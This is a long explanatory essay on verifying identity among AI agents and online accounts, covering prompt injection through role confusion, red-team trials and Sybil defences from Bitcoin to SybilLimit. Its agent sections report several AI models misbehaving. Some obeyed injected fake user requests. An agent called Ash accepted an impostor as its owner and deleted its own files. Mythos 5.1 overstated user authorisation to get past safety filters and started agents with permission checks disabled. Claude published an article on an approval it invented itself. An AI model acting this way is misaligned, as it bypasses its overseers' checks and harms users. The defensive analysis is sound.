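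Limits on activity would have prevented much of the flooding. The framework recommends hard limits on how fast an agent can act, but it leaves them to the organisation that deploys the agent. That works only if the organisation is honest, because a spammer will not slow down its own agents. The site can enforce the same limit without anyone's cooperation. On 5 February the four busiest accounts posted at least 118,199 comments, or about 20 a minute each. A limit of one comment a minute would have held them to 5,760 in total. But the operator could have restored the original volume with 83 accounts, and on Moltbook the additional 79 would have cost almost nothing. A site that limits how fast each account can post therefore also needs to limit the number of accounts or charge for each one.

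Another proposal is to look for groups of accounts that behave alike, and *MoltGraph* (2026) offers a dataset of Moltbook activity for developing such methods. The four accounts show that this can work, since their timing revealed them. Their share of comments fell to 0.5% over the following days, which Li attributes to action by the site. But a search for similar wording would have missed them, and a capable agent could also avoid the 12-second gaps by spreading its comments over the day. In Li's full dataset, 39% of the comments had no author's name, so a method that compares accounts could not have used them.

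The broader problem the framework addresses is that nobody in an open network has the authority to issue identities to every agent. Moltbook, by contrast, issued all the keys itself and could have refused to activate any agent without a verified owner. The problem begins when agents leave such a site. Commercial platforms can vouch for the agents they host, but an agent that someone runs on their own computer has no comparable issuer. If another service accepted a Moltbook identity as proof of who an agent was, it would be relying on Moltbook's checks, and Moltbook had not checked most agents in early 2026.

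## Shared chats and agent pipelines: how an agent decides who is speaking

Even when a platform can identify the account that sent a message, the agent receiving it may rely on weaker signs, such as a display name or a familiar tone. This happens because a language model gets all its information about a speaker from the text.

### One sequence of text

A language model processes its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. It contains the operator's instructions, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies, results from tools such as a web browser, and messages from other agents. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that software keeps these apart with a chat template, a set of formatting rules that puts special markers around each message and a role name, such as "user" or "tool", after the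 opening marker. Only the template can insert the markers. If a web page contains the same characters, the software converts them into ordinary text.

A model could therefore always find a message's role by going back to the last genuine marker and reading the word after it. Even a very small neural network could do this. But other rules work almost as well on training data, because short requests usually come from users and structured data usually comes from tools. A model that has learned such a shortcut can mistake a tool result for a user's message if it reads like a request. This is one form of prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads during a task takes control of the agent's actions.

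Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models identify roles by the markers or by the style of the text. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and estimates which role the model assigns to each token. They trained it on identical web text under different role markers, so it could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening that included the model's private reasoning. With correct markers, the probe gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being the model's own reasoning. The average was 83% without any markers and 85% when the researchers marked the whole conversation as the user's, so the style outweighed the marker.

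The probe's readings also predicted the agents' behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

Edelman and colleagues tested newer models on ordinary office tasks. An agent had to fetch information with one tool and act on it with another, but the fetched text contained a fake user request for a different, equally harmless task. Every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%) carried out the fake request more than 95% of the time. In a separate test with malicious requests, Claude Opus 5 complied with 28.6% of them when they came from the real user and 29.7% when they came from a tool result. Its refusals seem to have depended on the content of the request rather than its source. The researchers let the attacker insert any text, whereas some real tools filter what they pass on.

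Software outside the model can avoid this confusion because it has its own record of where each message came from. Suppose a web page contains the sentence "The account holder has approved this payment." A model has to interpret that sentence like any other text, but a payment program that looks for approvals only in its own database would never read it.

Even when a model parses every marker correctly, the markers identify only the channel each message came through. In a group chat, messages from several people may all arrive under the user role, with the senders' names included as ordinary text.

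### An agent that accepted a false owner

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the software behind many of Moltbook's agents, and each had its own virtual machine, files and email account. They also joined conversations on Discord, a chat service. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner who set it up and controlled its permissions, but other people could write to it too.

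An agent called Ash belonged to a researcher named Chris. When another participant repeatedly asked it for sensitive information, Ash refused and said that such requests should go to Chris. The participant then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's user ID, which Discord keeps constant, was the same, and refused again.

The same participant then opened a new private channel, still using the name Chris. Ash could not see the earlier conversation from that channel and accepted the participant as its owner. It deleted the files that stored its memory, tool settings and personality, changed its name and reassigned administrative access.

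Ash succeeded in the shared channel because it saw one account use two names. It had not checked the account against a record of its owner's, and in the new channel it could see only one name. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's fixed user ID in the agent's system instructions so that it can check the sender's account in any Discord channel. But Ash could edit its own instruction files, so an attacker who won its trust in some other way might have persuaded it to replace the ID.

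The trial shows that this kind of impersonation is possible, but not how often it works. Several researchers had tried to pose as an owner and failed before one succeeded, and the study was not designed to estimate failure rates. The weakness remained after the two weeks ended, when a researcher posing as Chris got Ash to email all its contacts a false accusation against someone.

Two other agents, Doug and Mira, did better when a researcher emailed them claiming to be their real owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts. Both agents rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking Andy's Discord account, which was one of the accounts supposedly stolen. A thief using that account would have given the same answer. Doug and Mira also treated each other's agreement as extra evidence, although both were relying on the same account. Ash used a different model, so we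 can't tell whether the model or the type of deception explains the better result.

An agent can also refuse an impostor without having worked out who is speaking. In another trial, an agent dismissed more than 14 variations of a message with fake administrator tags, calling them "words in angle brackets". However, the messages asked for restricted technical information, which the agent might have refused to give anyone. Even an agent that identifies a speaker correctly needs a rule about what that speaker may ask for. Ash, for example, gave a list of 124 emails to a researcher who was not its owner and did not pretend to be. Most of the emails had nothing to do with him.

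### Identity by position in a pipeline

In a pipeline, agents pass work to one another, often without a person checking each step. One agent might plan a task, others research it or write code, and another review the result. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, point out that current frameworks identify an agent by its position in the workflow, so any process that answers at the researcher's position is treated as the researcher.

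They contrast this with a rule based on credentials. A process p should count as agent a only if

verify(p, a) = 1,

where verify is a cryptographic check of a lasting credential that belongs to a. Without this check, p counts as a whenever it answers from a's position and in the right format.

The difference matters when software retries a failed call, because another process may answer the retry. Bappy and colleagues examined 147 records of runs from TRAIL, a collection of agent traces with human-labelled errors. In 45 of them, agents retried calls after errors, and nothing verified that the new call reached the same endpoint. These runs involved no attacker, so they are evidence of a missing check, not of a substitution.

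The study reports the broader weakness, which it calls silent agent substitution, in 77 of the 147 traces. This figure probably overstates the danger of one agent replacing another, because it includes a set of programming tasks that each used only one agent. A single agent can repeat calls to its tools, but there is no second agent for an impostor to replace. The rate was 83.9% in those tasks, compared with 44.0% in the set of tasks that used two tiers of agents.

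To test the effects of substitution, the researchers built a pipeline of ten agents and replaced some of them with impostors, including up to two of three agents working in parallel. In 76% to 78% of cases, depending on the model, later agents accepted the impostor's output and passed it on. The pipeline recovered from at most 22% of successful substitutions, even though it included agents assigned to review the work.

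Bappy and colleagues conclude that security depends on the pipeline's structure and not on the model. The similar results for GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 support this, but their mathematical argument adds little. They define a successful attack as a failure of one of the missing checks, which excludes by definition any chance that a better model would notice the impostor. The experiment also started with the impostors already in place. Inside one company, an attacker would first have to break into the system that routes the messages. When a pipeline sends work to outside services, an agent's position in the pipeline is a much weaker guide to who is speaking, because the operators of those services decide which process answers.

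### Approvals that no user gave

An agent can also get the speaker wrong when there is no impostor. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, the programmer Gareth Dwyer describes asking Anthropic's coding agent to list the five worst errors in a draft article. Claude listed them, then wrote itself a message saying that the errors were intentional and that it should publish the article, which it did. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude replied, "Ha, no that was your message!"

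Dwyer's follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), collects similar reports from other users. In one, Claude asked, "Shall I commit this progress?" and then treated its own question as the user's approval. In another, it told itself to shut down a rented server and attributed the instruction to the user.

There are at least two possible explanations. Dwyer suspected the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and assembles its input. If the harness put the user's marker on the model's own text, Claude's answer to Dwyer was false but consistent with the record it had. However, readers reported similar mistakes with other interfaces and models, often in conversations close to the maximum length, which suggests that a model may sometimes misread a correctly marked sequence. A screenshot does not show the role markers the model received, so checking them requires the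 full input. Under either explanation, these cases look more like error than deception.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that during use inside the company, Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission hooks, which are programs that check an agent's actions before they run. Sometimes it did this by overstating what the user had authorised. In a few cases it started further agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, which could still mean almost 100 cases in a million.

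Anthropic reports that the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own, and that monitoring found no long-term strategic deception. The model could still have been deceptive on a smaller scale. Someone who exaggerates their authority to get past a guard is deceiving the guard, even if they are running an errand for their employer. But this is deception only if they know they are exaggerating, and the published summary doesn't establish that the model knew.

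Evidence from the earlier Mythos 5 makes this more plausible. Anthropic examined that model's internal activity and found signs that it was aware its reckless or destructive actions were transgressive as it took them. The finding covers such actions in general, so it doesn't show that Mythos 5.1 knowingly misreported approvals. It would help to compare how often the model invents permissions with how often it forgets them. If it simply had a poor record of what users had said, it should sometimes forget permissions they had given. Monitors may miss those mistakes, though, because an agent that forgets a permission only asks again.

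An agent can also rely on a false statement that really did come from its apparent source. In four cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude attacked real systems after reading in the test's instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. Claude did not invent this assurance, so even a perfect check of its source would not have caught the error. How Claude should have reacted to signs that the assurance was wrong is a separate question.

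Most of these cases involve Anthropic's models, but that may reflect how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models behave. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 24 incidents from public documents in its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post.

### Remedies and the judgement they still require

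**Trained priority among roles.** Developers train models to put the operator's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in a tool result. This can greatly reduce successful attacks. Anthropic reports that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The lowest rate for another developer's model was 9.2%.

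These results do not show that the model can identify who is speaking. The benchmark's attacks aim at serious harm, such as data theft, so a model can resist them by recognising dangerous requests. The false requests that fooled nearly every model in Edelman and colleagues' test were harmless. When the same researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to ignore misleading content, it remained vulnerable to most imitations of message structure. Training against false structure gave no protection against misleading content. A model trained to prioritise some speakers' instructions over others must therefore still judge both who is speaking and whether to obey. Such training also helps little when the real user claims a permission they don't have. Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

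Developers can also check who the model thinks is speaking. The software that assembles the input records each message's true role, so it can raise an alarm when the model treats part of a tool result as the user's words. Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model who had written each passage. This worked until the injected text included instructions on how to answer. The method then caught almost none of the attacks on one model and only a quarter on the other. They next used a probe of the model's internal activity, which separated normal conversations from attacks almost perfectly, including attacks that the questions had missed. The probe requires access to the model's internals, and it doesn't detect injections that aren't disguised as someone else's words.

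In Anthropic's auto mode, probes inspect the results that tools return, and a separate classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous. In 1,100 attempts to hijack Fable 5.1 through a browser, 29 succeeded without these safeguards and none succeeded with them. In a harder coding test, which used the probes but not the classifier, 12.8% of attempts succeeded. The attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, and succeeded at least once in 36 of them. These safeguards don't depend on the agent's account of what it is doing, but they still rely on a model's judgement of what looks suspicious.

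**Authenticated message channels.** A chat platform can attach a fixed user ID to every message, and agents in a pipeline can sign their outputs. Bappy and colleagues recommend giving each agent cryptographic credentials and requiring a quorum, meaning that several agents must agree before the pipeline accepts a result. A quorum helps only if no single party controls enough agents to reach it.

It is safer for the software to act on the result of the identity check than to pass that result to the model as text. If the software adds a line saying "verified owner", the model has to interpret it like any other text, and an attacker can try to imitate it. In Ash's case, the software could have withheld the tools for deleting files from every conversation except those with Chris's user ID. Someone using another account could not then have deleted files by convincing the model that they were Chris.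 But the model would still have had to decide which of Chris's instructions were sensible, and the check would have failed if someone had stolen Chris's account.

**Approval records outside the agent's reach.** The same principle can prevent invented approvals. Before an important action, software shows the user exactly what the agent proposes to do. If the user confirms, the software stores the approval in a database that the agent cannot write to. The tool that performs the action checks for a matching record and refuses to proceed without one. In Dwyer's case, the publishing tool would have found no approval and refused to publish, whether the harness had mislabelled the message or the model had misread it or lied.

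The protection depends on the tool refusing by default. Mythos 5.1's workarounds show that a capable agent may find a way past a permission check that is broken or that the agent can switch off. Broad approvals also leave part of the decision to the agent. If a user approves "publishing finished articles", the agent has to judge whether an article is finished. Approving a specific text avoids this. But users who have to approve every small step may stop reading the requests, so operators will probably have to reserve such specific approvals for actions that could do significant damage or are hard to undo.

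An approval record is reliable even if the agent is dishonest, but the operator must install it and keep it honestly. A stranger who deals with the agent cannot see the record and must take the agent's word that its principal agreed, unless the agent provides proof that the stranger's own software can verify, such as a signed delegation.

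## Bitcoin: making influence cost computing power or money

Ten agents that contact a website may all work for one party, even if each presents a valid key and a signed delegation. John Douceur concluded in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that the members of an open network can't in practice detect this without an authority that registers everyone. Bitcoin, a digital currency proposed in 2008, works without solving this problem because it bases influence on computing work instead of the number of members.

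### What members can find out by themselves

In Douceur's model, each participant broadcasts messages to all the others, and every message arrives within a fixed time. Correct participants follow the rules and present one identity each, while faulty ones can do anything their resources allow. An identity can be as simple as the hash of a public key, so nobody can forge someone else's. Real networks are less orderly, so a defence that fails in the model should also fail in practice.

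A participant can test newcomers directly or rely on identities it has already accepted. A direct test sets a task that takes up most of some resource, so that a weak machine can do it only once in the time allowed. Suppose an attacker has ρ times the resources of the weakest machine that the network wants to admit. Douceur's first result is that the attacker can present

g = ⌊ρ⌋

identities, where the brackets mean rounding down. The test has to be easy enough for the weakest machine, so an attacker with 40.5 times its resources can pass 40 times.

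Douceur describes tests of communication, storage and computation. In the last of these, the tester sends a large random number y and asks for two values x and z such that

the last n bits of hash(x | y | z) are all zero,

where | means joining the values end to end. With a good hash function, the only way to find them is trial and error. Each extra zero bit doubles the average work, and n = 20 takes about a million tries, but the tester can check the answer with a single hash.

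The second result is that an attacker can present any number of identities if the tests don't all happen at once, because a machine that has passed one test is free to take the next. Storage tests are a partial exception. A tester can send each identity a large amount of random data and keep asking for excerpts, so the attacker can't reuse the same disk space for another identity. But the data must fill most of a participant's storage, which leaves honest participants little room for anything else.

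Vouching has the same weaknesses. Suppose a newcomer is accepted once q accepted identities vouch for it. By the third result, a group of |F| attackers can then create unlimited identities if |F| ≥ q, or if their combined resources at least equal those of q + |F| of the weakest machines. Combined resources that large let the group pass the direct test q times, even after rounding each attacker's share down to a whole number of identities. Those q identities can then vouch for any number of others.

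The fourth result applies when the |C| correct participants accept newcomers at different times. Even an attacker with the weakest permitted machine can then present

g = ⌊|C| / q⌋

identities, because it can earn a separate set of q vouchers for each one.

The table applies this to a network of 1,000 correct participants that requires five vouchers. Such a network loses its Byzantine guarantee at 500 fabricated peers.

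| How the network admits newcomers | What the attackers have | Identities they can present |
|---|---|---|
| Direct tests, all at once | the resources of 500 of the weakest machines | 500 |
| Direct tests of one minute each, one after another | one of the weakest machines | 500 in under nine hours, with no upper limit |
| Vouching | three attackers with the resources of eight of the weakest machines | unlimited |
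| Vouching, without coordinated timing | one of the weakest machines | 200 |

In the last case, three such attackers would hold 600 of 1,600 names.

### Why Douceur thought an authority was necessary

The tests work only if all participants have nearly the same resources, if everyone tests all identities at the same moment, and if each identity needs more participants to vouch for it than there are faulty participants in the whole system. Douceur argued that designers of a large network can neither assume these conditions nor create them. Someone therefore has to certify which names belong to different parties.

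That authority is not always obvious. Some systems identify members by their internet addresses, and so rely on the organisations that allocate them. Douceur warned that changes made for unrelated reasons can undermine such a system, citing a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses. GitHub's screening in the UK test similarly relied on email providers.

Puzzles are still useful for other purposes, such as protecting servers from floods of connections. In the late 1990s, cryptographers proposed client puzzles, which a server under attack sends to everyone who tries to connect. An ordinary visitor solves one in a moment, but someone who opens thousands of connections needs thousands of times the computing power. The puzzles only have to slow the flood down, so it doesn't matter how many people are behind it.

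A puzzle is much weaker as an entry fee for accounts. Suppose each account requires a puzzle that takes ten seconds on a processor rented for five cents an hour. Opening 500 accounts would take about 83 minutes and cost about 7 cents. To raise the price to $5 per account, the puzzle would have to run for 100 hours. Every honest newcomer would have to wait that long too, and a capable agent can wait more easily than a person.

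### How Bitcoin counts work

*Bitcoin*, by the pseudonymous Satoshi Nakamoto, proposes electronic money that works without a bank. Signatures can show that a coin's owner agreed to pass it on, but a dishonest owner can sign the same coin over to two people, and both signatures will be valid. A bank prevents this by keeping the only ledger. Without a bank, the participants have to agree on which payment came first. Nakamoto rejected giving each internet address one vote, because anyone who could obtain many addresses would win the vote.

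Bitcoin settles the order of payments as follows:

1. Participants called miners gather new payments into a block, which also includes the hash of the previous block.
2. Each miner varies a number in its block until the block's hash begins with a required number of zeros. This is called proof of work, and resembles Douceur's puzzle.
3. The first miner to succeed broadcasts the block and receives new coins and fees. The others check the block and start building the next one on top of it.
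4. If two versions of the history exist, participants follow the one that took more work.

A miner with a share s of the total computing power finds the next block with probability s. If it splits that power evenly among a thousand invented miners, each has a probability of s/1,000 and together they still have s, so inventing them doesn't raise its chance.

This also removes the timing problem in Douceur's second result, where an attacker does the work once and keeps the identity for good. A Bitcoin miner has no lasting identity, and once it stops working it has no influence over new blocks. Miners still have unequal resources, but this no longer defeats the test, because nobody assumes that each miner is a different party. Nakamoto recommended using a new key pair for every payment to protect users' privacy.

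### The majority assumption

The system is secure only while honest miners have more computing power than any group of attackers. Let p be the probability that an honest miner finds the next block and q = 1 − p the probability that the attacker does. If p > q, an attacker who is z blocks behind will ever catch up with probability

(q/p)^z.

If q ≥ p, the probability is 1. For an attacker with 30% of the computing power who is five blocks behind, it is (0.3/0.7)⁵, or about 1.4%.

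A seller who waits for five blocks has less protection than this suggests, because a dishonest buyer can start work on an alternative history as soon as the payment goes out. While the honest miners find five blocks, the buyer finds an average of 5 × 0.3/0.7, or about two. Nakamoto accounted for this head start by averaging over the number of blocks the buyer might have found, which raises the calculated probability of success from 1.4% to 17.7%.

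The same calculation gives the number of blocks a seller must wait for to keep the risk below 0.1%. The times assume one block every ten minutes.

| Attacker's share of computing power | Blocks to wait | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 50 minutes |
| 20% | 11 | just under 2 hours |
| 30% | 24 | 4 hours |
| 40% | 89 | about 15 hours |
| 45% | 340 | over 2 days |
| 50% or more | no wait is long enough | – |

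Even an attacker with most of the computing power can't take other people's coins or create coins out of nothing, since other participants reject invalid payments, but it can reverse its own recent payments. Nakamoto expected a greedy attacker with that much power to earn more by mining honestly, because fraud would also reduce the value of its own coins. That argument is reasonable for an attacker who wants to get rich in bitcoin, but it doesn't cover one who would benefit from the currency's collapse.

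### Stakes and forfeitable deposits

Proof of work requires honest miners to keep using electricity. Proof of stake instead requires participants, called validators, to lock up some of the currency as a deposit. The software selects who proposes the next block in a lottery weighted by deposit size, and the other validators vote on the block, with their votes weighted the same way. Ethereum, the best-known blockchain after Bitcoin, switched to proof of stake in 2022.

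As with mining, splitting a deposit among many names doesn't increase its weight. The Byzantine limit of one third applies to money instead of names. If honest validators have locked $10 million, an attacker needs another $5 million to reach a third of the total, whether it uses one name or 10,000.

Deposits also make punishment possible. If a validator signs two conflicting blocks, the two signatures prove its misconduct, and the software can confiscate part of its deposit. In contrast, a failed attack on Bitcoin wastes the attacker's electricity but leaves it with its machines.

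The threat works only for misconduct that somebody can prove. If a cheat forfeits a deposit D with probability d, the expected loss is d × D, which has to exceed the gain from cheating to deter it. If a platform confiscates a $60 deposit in one case out of ten, a cheat loses $6 on average, so the deposit deters only frauds worth less than that. Two conflicting signatures are easy to prove, but a false product review or a secret link between two accounts usually isn't. Some agent registries also use deposits and have the same problem.

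The deposit also has to stay locked for as long as the name has influence. If a site returned the money right after sign-up, an attacker could open any number of accounts with the same $5. This is Douceur's second result, with money in place of processor time.

A stake limits a validator's voting power but not the other damage it can do. In November 2026, someone stole about $12.6 million from Chainflip, a service for exchanging coins between blockchains. Onchain Diary's *Chainflip* traces the theft to a validator account that had put up the minimum deposit and never obtained a vote. The attacker used a software flaw to take the keys to the funds.

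### A capable agent with a budget

Bitcoin's method doesn't depend on the attacker being honest. A capable agent can run any software, lie about what it is and write persuasively under a thousand names, but to gain influence it still has to produce the hashes or lock up the money. Honest participants, however, must not only follow the rules but also hold most of the computing power or money and commit it to the system.

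This protects a large currency well but a small community poorly. If 1,000 members have each locked $5, an attacker needs only a little over $5,000 for a majority. The protection also depends on the type of resource. Bitcoin miners use chips that do nothing but compute the required hash, so a party with many ordinary processors would have little influence over Bitcoin but could use them very effectively against a sign-up puzzle designed for laptops.

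A charge for each name is most useful against attacks that need many names. On Moltbook, a locked deposit of $5 per agent would have tied up $7.5 million for the 1.5 million registrations. But the four accounts that wrote almost a third of the early comments would have needed only $20 in deposits. A charge of one cent per comment would have cost their operator about $1,300. The agent in the UK test needed two accounts to create the appearance of support, so a deposit would have stopped it only if it had no money or the deposit was too high for most honest users.

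The method also can't provide one vote per person. Someone with 20% of the stake has 20% of the votes, even among a million participants, and a person with no money to lock has none. This may be acceptable for ordering payments, where the aim is to make fraud expensive. It is harder to defend when a platform wants to know how many independent people support a proposal. A thousand deposits prove that money was locked, but they don't show who locked it or whether more than one party did.

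### Giveaways that counted wallets

In token giveaways, known as airdrops, a project rewards early users by sending tokens to their wallets. A wallet is essentially a key pair, so anyone can create thousands for free. *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025) lists abuse of giveaways among the main uses of multiple addresses, along with manipulating markets and influencing votes. If each wallet receives a reward r and costs c to prepare, extra wallets are profitable whenever r > c.

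In 2024 LayerZero, whose software connects different blockchains, prepared to distribute tokens after almost six million addresses had used it. In its announcement, *Addressing Sybil Activity* (Mitch, 2024), LayerZero complained of single parties with up to thousands of addresses, and of users who moved one cent back and forth between blockchains to look active. Anyone who confessed within 14 days would keep 15% of their tokens. After that, any cheats LayerZero identified would get nothing, and anyone who reported a cheat could earn 10% of that cheat's tokens.

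Someone who expects to be caught with probability d keeps an average share of 1 − d by staying silent, so confessing is the better bet only if d is above 85%. The owners of up to 100,000 addresses confessed, according to LayerZero's chief executive, Bryan Pellegrino (ForkLog, 2024). LayerZero then published a list of 803,093 suspected addresses, about 13% of the total. Many owners seem to have thought they had a good chance of escaping, although some on the list may have had nothing to confess.

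The list was uncertain. Invezz's *LayerZero flags over 800k sybil addresses in airdrop farming crackdown* (2024) reports that LayerZero began with two million suspects and used the confessions to refine its criteria. The Defiant's *LayerZero Labs identifies 800,000 potential sybil addresses in public list* quotes LayerZero's warning that the list was preliminary and that the company might remove addresses from it.

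Free names also caused problems in the hunt for cheats. ForkLog describes users complaining about knowingly false reports on GitHub and trying to get the accusers' accounts removed. Soon afterwards, a new account appeared with a new list. Pellegrino proposed that anyone submitting a report should first deposit 0.02 ETH, worth about $60 at the time.

A giveaway by the trading start-up aPriori in October 2025 went worse. DL News' *YZi Labs-backed Apriori in crosshairs as suspicious wallets claim 80% of airdrop* found that more than 5,800 wallets, all funded by the same 13 wallets, had claimed about 80% of the tokens on one of the two blockchains involved. *Live on Monad + Latest Insights*, by the analytics firm Bubblemaps, attributed 60% of the whole giveaway to a single party. ForkLog reports that Bubblemaps counted 14,000 wallets and that the party kept adding addresses after the main distribution,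 which may partly explain why the counts differ.

Each wallet started with 0.001 BNB, that blockchain's currency, to pay for transactions. Across 14,000 wallets, this was 14 BNB, or about $15,000 at the time. The giveaway was 12% of all aPriori tokens, so 60% of it was 7.2% of the supply. When the token's market value reached $300 million, this share was worth at least $21 million on paper, although selling it all at once would have lowered the price.

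The cluster's owner remains unknown. Someone funded many of the wallets before aPriori announced which blockchain it would use, and DL News notes that insiders have farmed their own projects' giveaways before. If an insider was responsible, stricter tests for outsiders would not have helped. There is no sign that either case required an AI agent, since an ordinary script can operate thousands of wallets. But capable agents could make such wallets harder to detect by giving each one a more varied and plausible history.

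The giveaways failed because the projects rewarded wallets. The blockchains still recorded every payment accurately, so these failures don't count against proof of work or proof of stake. If aPriori had given out tokens in proportion to the money users had locked for several months, a user would have gained nothing by splitting that money among 14,000 wallets. But most of the tokens would then have gone to the richest users, and a project trying to build a community rarely wants that.

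### What agents already spend

Agents can already pay for things without asking anyone. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes how developers put digital dollars into an agent's wallet, which the agent uses to buy data, computing power or help from other models. By the third quarter of 2026, the blockchain Base had recorded more than 138 million payments through x402, a system built for this purpose. More than 87% of them were for less than ten cents. Half of new wallets made their first payment within 18 minutes of receiving money.

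The number of payments is a poor measure of how many independent agents there are. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 136.7 million x402 payments on Base to see whether the money left the payer's own group of wallets. It classified 21.2% of the payments as fictitious, because a wallet had paid itself or the money had circulated within a closed group. Another 63.8% took place inside clusters of linked wallets. These may be genuine, since a company that manages wallets for its customers' agents may fund them all from one account. The remaining 15% went to recipients outside any cluster the researchers could identify.

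Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce the entire payment count for about $355,583 in transaction fees, or a quarter of a cent per payment. The companies that relay x402 payments cover these fees, and a party that pays itself still has the money afterwards. So a platform that ranked agents by the number or amounts of their payments would reward whoever moved the same money around most often. Payments can limit fabricated peers only if the money goes to someone else or stays locked, and the party that gains the influence bears the cost.

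The sums that agents demonstrably control are still small. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) started with $52.7 million in x402 payments on three blockchains and removed the flows that didn't look like trade, leaving $25.6 million. Roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million of that (0.6% to 7.5%) appeared to come from agents. The range is wide because scripts and agents leave the same record. Hodge's tests also exclude agents that repeatedly pay one fixed price, so the true figure could be higher.

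A principal can give an agent as much money as it likes, so an attacker's budget can exceed what agents spend now. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) warns that agents with cryptocurrency could also buy computing power. Switching from deposits to puzzles would then do little to keep out a well-funded agent. A network's operator has to estimate how much an attacker could gain by controlling the network and whether honest members would be willing to lock up enough money to make the attack unprofitable.

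## SybilLimit: trusting accounts through their social ties

Fabricated peers can vouch for one another without limit, but an attacker has to persuade honest people one at a time to vouch for them. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) used this difference to create a test that members of a network can run without a central authority. *SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) reduced the number of fabricated peers that pass by a factor of nearly 200 in a simulated network of a million users.

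Both methods start from a network of trust. Two participants have a link if they know each other well, for example as relatives or colleagues, and trust each other not to run fabricated peers. A link between a fabricated peer and an honest participant is called an attack edge, and the attacker gets one only by winning that participant's trust. If there are a million fabricated peers and 50 attack edges, every path from the fabricated peers to the honest participants crosses at least one of those 50 edges. Ordinary social networks rarely have such a narrow bottleneck.

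### How SybilGuard tests a newcomer

No participant needs to see the whole network, because each one passes messages only to its own neighbours:

1. Each participant draws up a fixed random table that assigns every incoming link its own outgoing link. A message that arrives from Alice might always go on to Bob, for example.
2. Each participant sends its public key along a route that follows these tables for a set number of steps, w. In a network of a million, w is roughly 2,000. The participants along the route record the key.
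3. A participant who has to decide about a newcomer compares the newcomer's route with its own. It accepts the newcomer if the routes cross and the participant at the crossing has the newcomer's key on record.

Two honest participants will probably pass this test if the network is fast mixing, meaning that a random walk's position soon depends very little on where it started. In a network of n members, each route then visits about √n nearly random ones, and two random samples of that size are likely to overlap. This is a version of the birthday paradox: in a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday.

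Because the tables are fixed, two routes that enter an honest participant over the same link also leave over the same link, and they stay together from then on. All routes that come in over one attack edge therefore merge, and they can differ only in how many steps they have left. That leaves at most w different routes, and since each can register only one key, at most w fabricated peers get in per attack edge. This limit holds even if the attacker breaks every rule on its own side, because honest participants control the route once it crosses the attack edge.

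A route can also go wrong in the other direction, by wandering from the honest side into the attacker's. With g attack edges, the probability of this for a random honest participant is at most

g × w / n.

For 100 attack edges, 2,000 steps and a million participants, this comes to 20%.

### Shorter routes in SybilLimit

SybilLimit replaces the single long route with thousands of short ones, each only about log n steps long. In the simulation with a million users, each participant had 10,000 routes of ten steps. The test has three parts:

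1. The newcomer registers its key at the end of each of its routes, under the last link that the route used.
2. The participant running the test looks for links at which one of its own routes and one of the newcomer's both ended. There must be at least one, and the participant there must confirm the registration.
3. The participant credits the newcomer to whichever of these matching links it has used least so far. If this would push the link's count far above the average, it rejects the newcomer.

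The simulated network had about 10.9 million links, or 21.9 million counting both directions. If the routes end at random, two sets of 10,000 routes will match 10,000² / 21.9 million ≈ 4.6 times on average. The probability that an honest newcomer gets at least one match is then about 1 − e^(−4.6), or 99%. An attacker has fewer chances to register keys than before, because a ten-step route that crosses an attack edge can end in only a few places.

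Some of a participant's 10,000 routes will probably enter the attacker's side. Without the third part of the test, the attacker could use those routes to bring in as many accounts as it wanted.

### The guarantee in a network of a million

SybilGuard limits the number of fabricated peers accepted per attack edge to the order of √n × log n, as long as the number of attack edges grows more slowly than √n / log n. SybilLimit lowers that limit to the order of log n and only requires the number of attack edges to grow more slowly than n / log n. Both guarantees hold with high probability for all but a small fraction of honest participants.

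These formulas describe growth and leave out constant factors, so they give only rough estimates for a particular network. For a million users, √n × log n is about 13,800 and log n is about 13.8, using natural logarithms. In simulations, the actual figures were about 2,000 and 10. The table multiplies both by the number of attack edges.

| Attack edges | SybilGuard, formula | SybilGuard, simulated rate | SybilLimit, formula | SybilLimit, simulated rate |
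|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 million | 200,000 | 1,400 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 14 million | 2 million | 14,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 138 million | 20 million | 138,000 | 100,000 |

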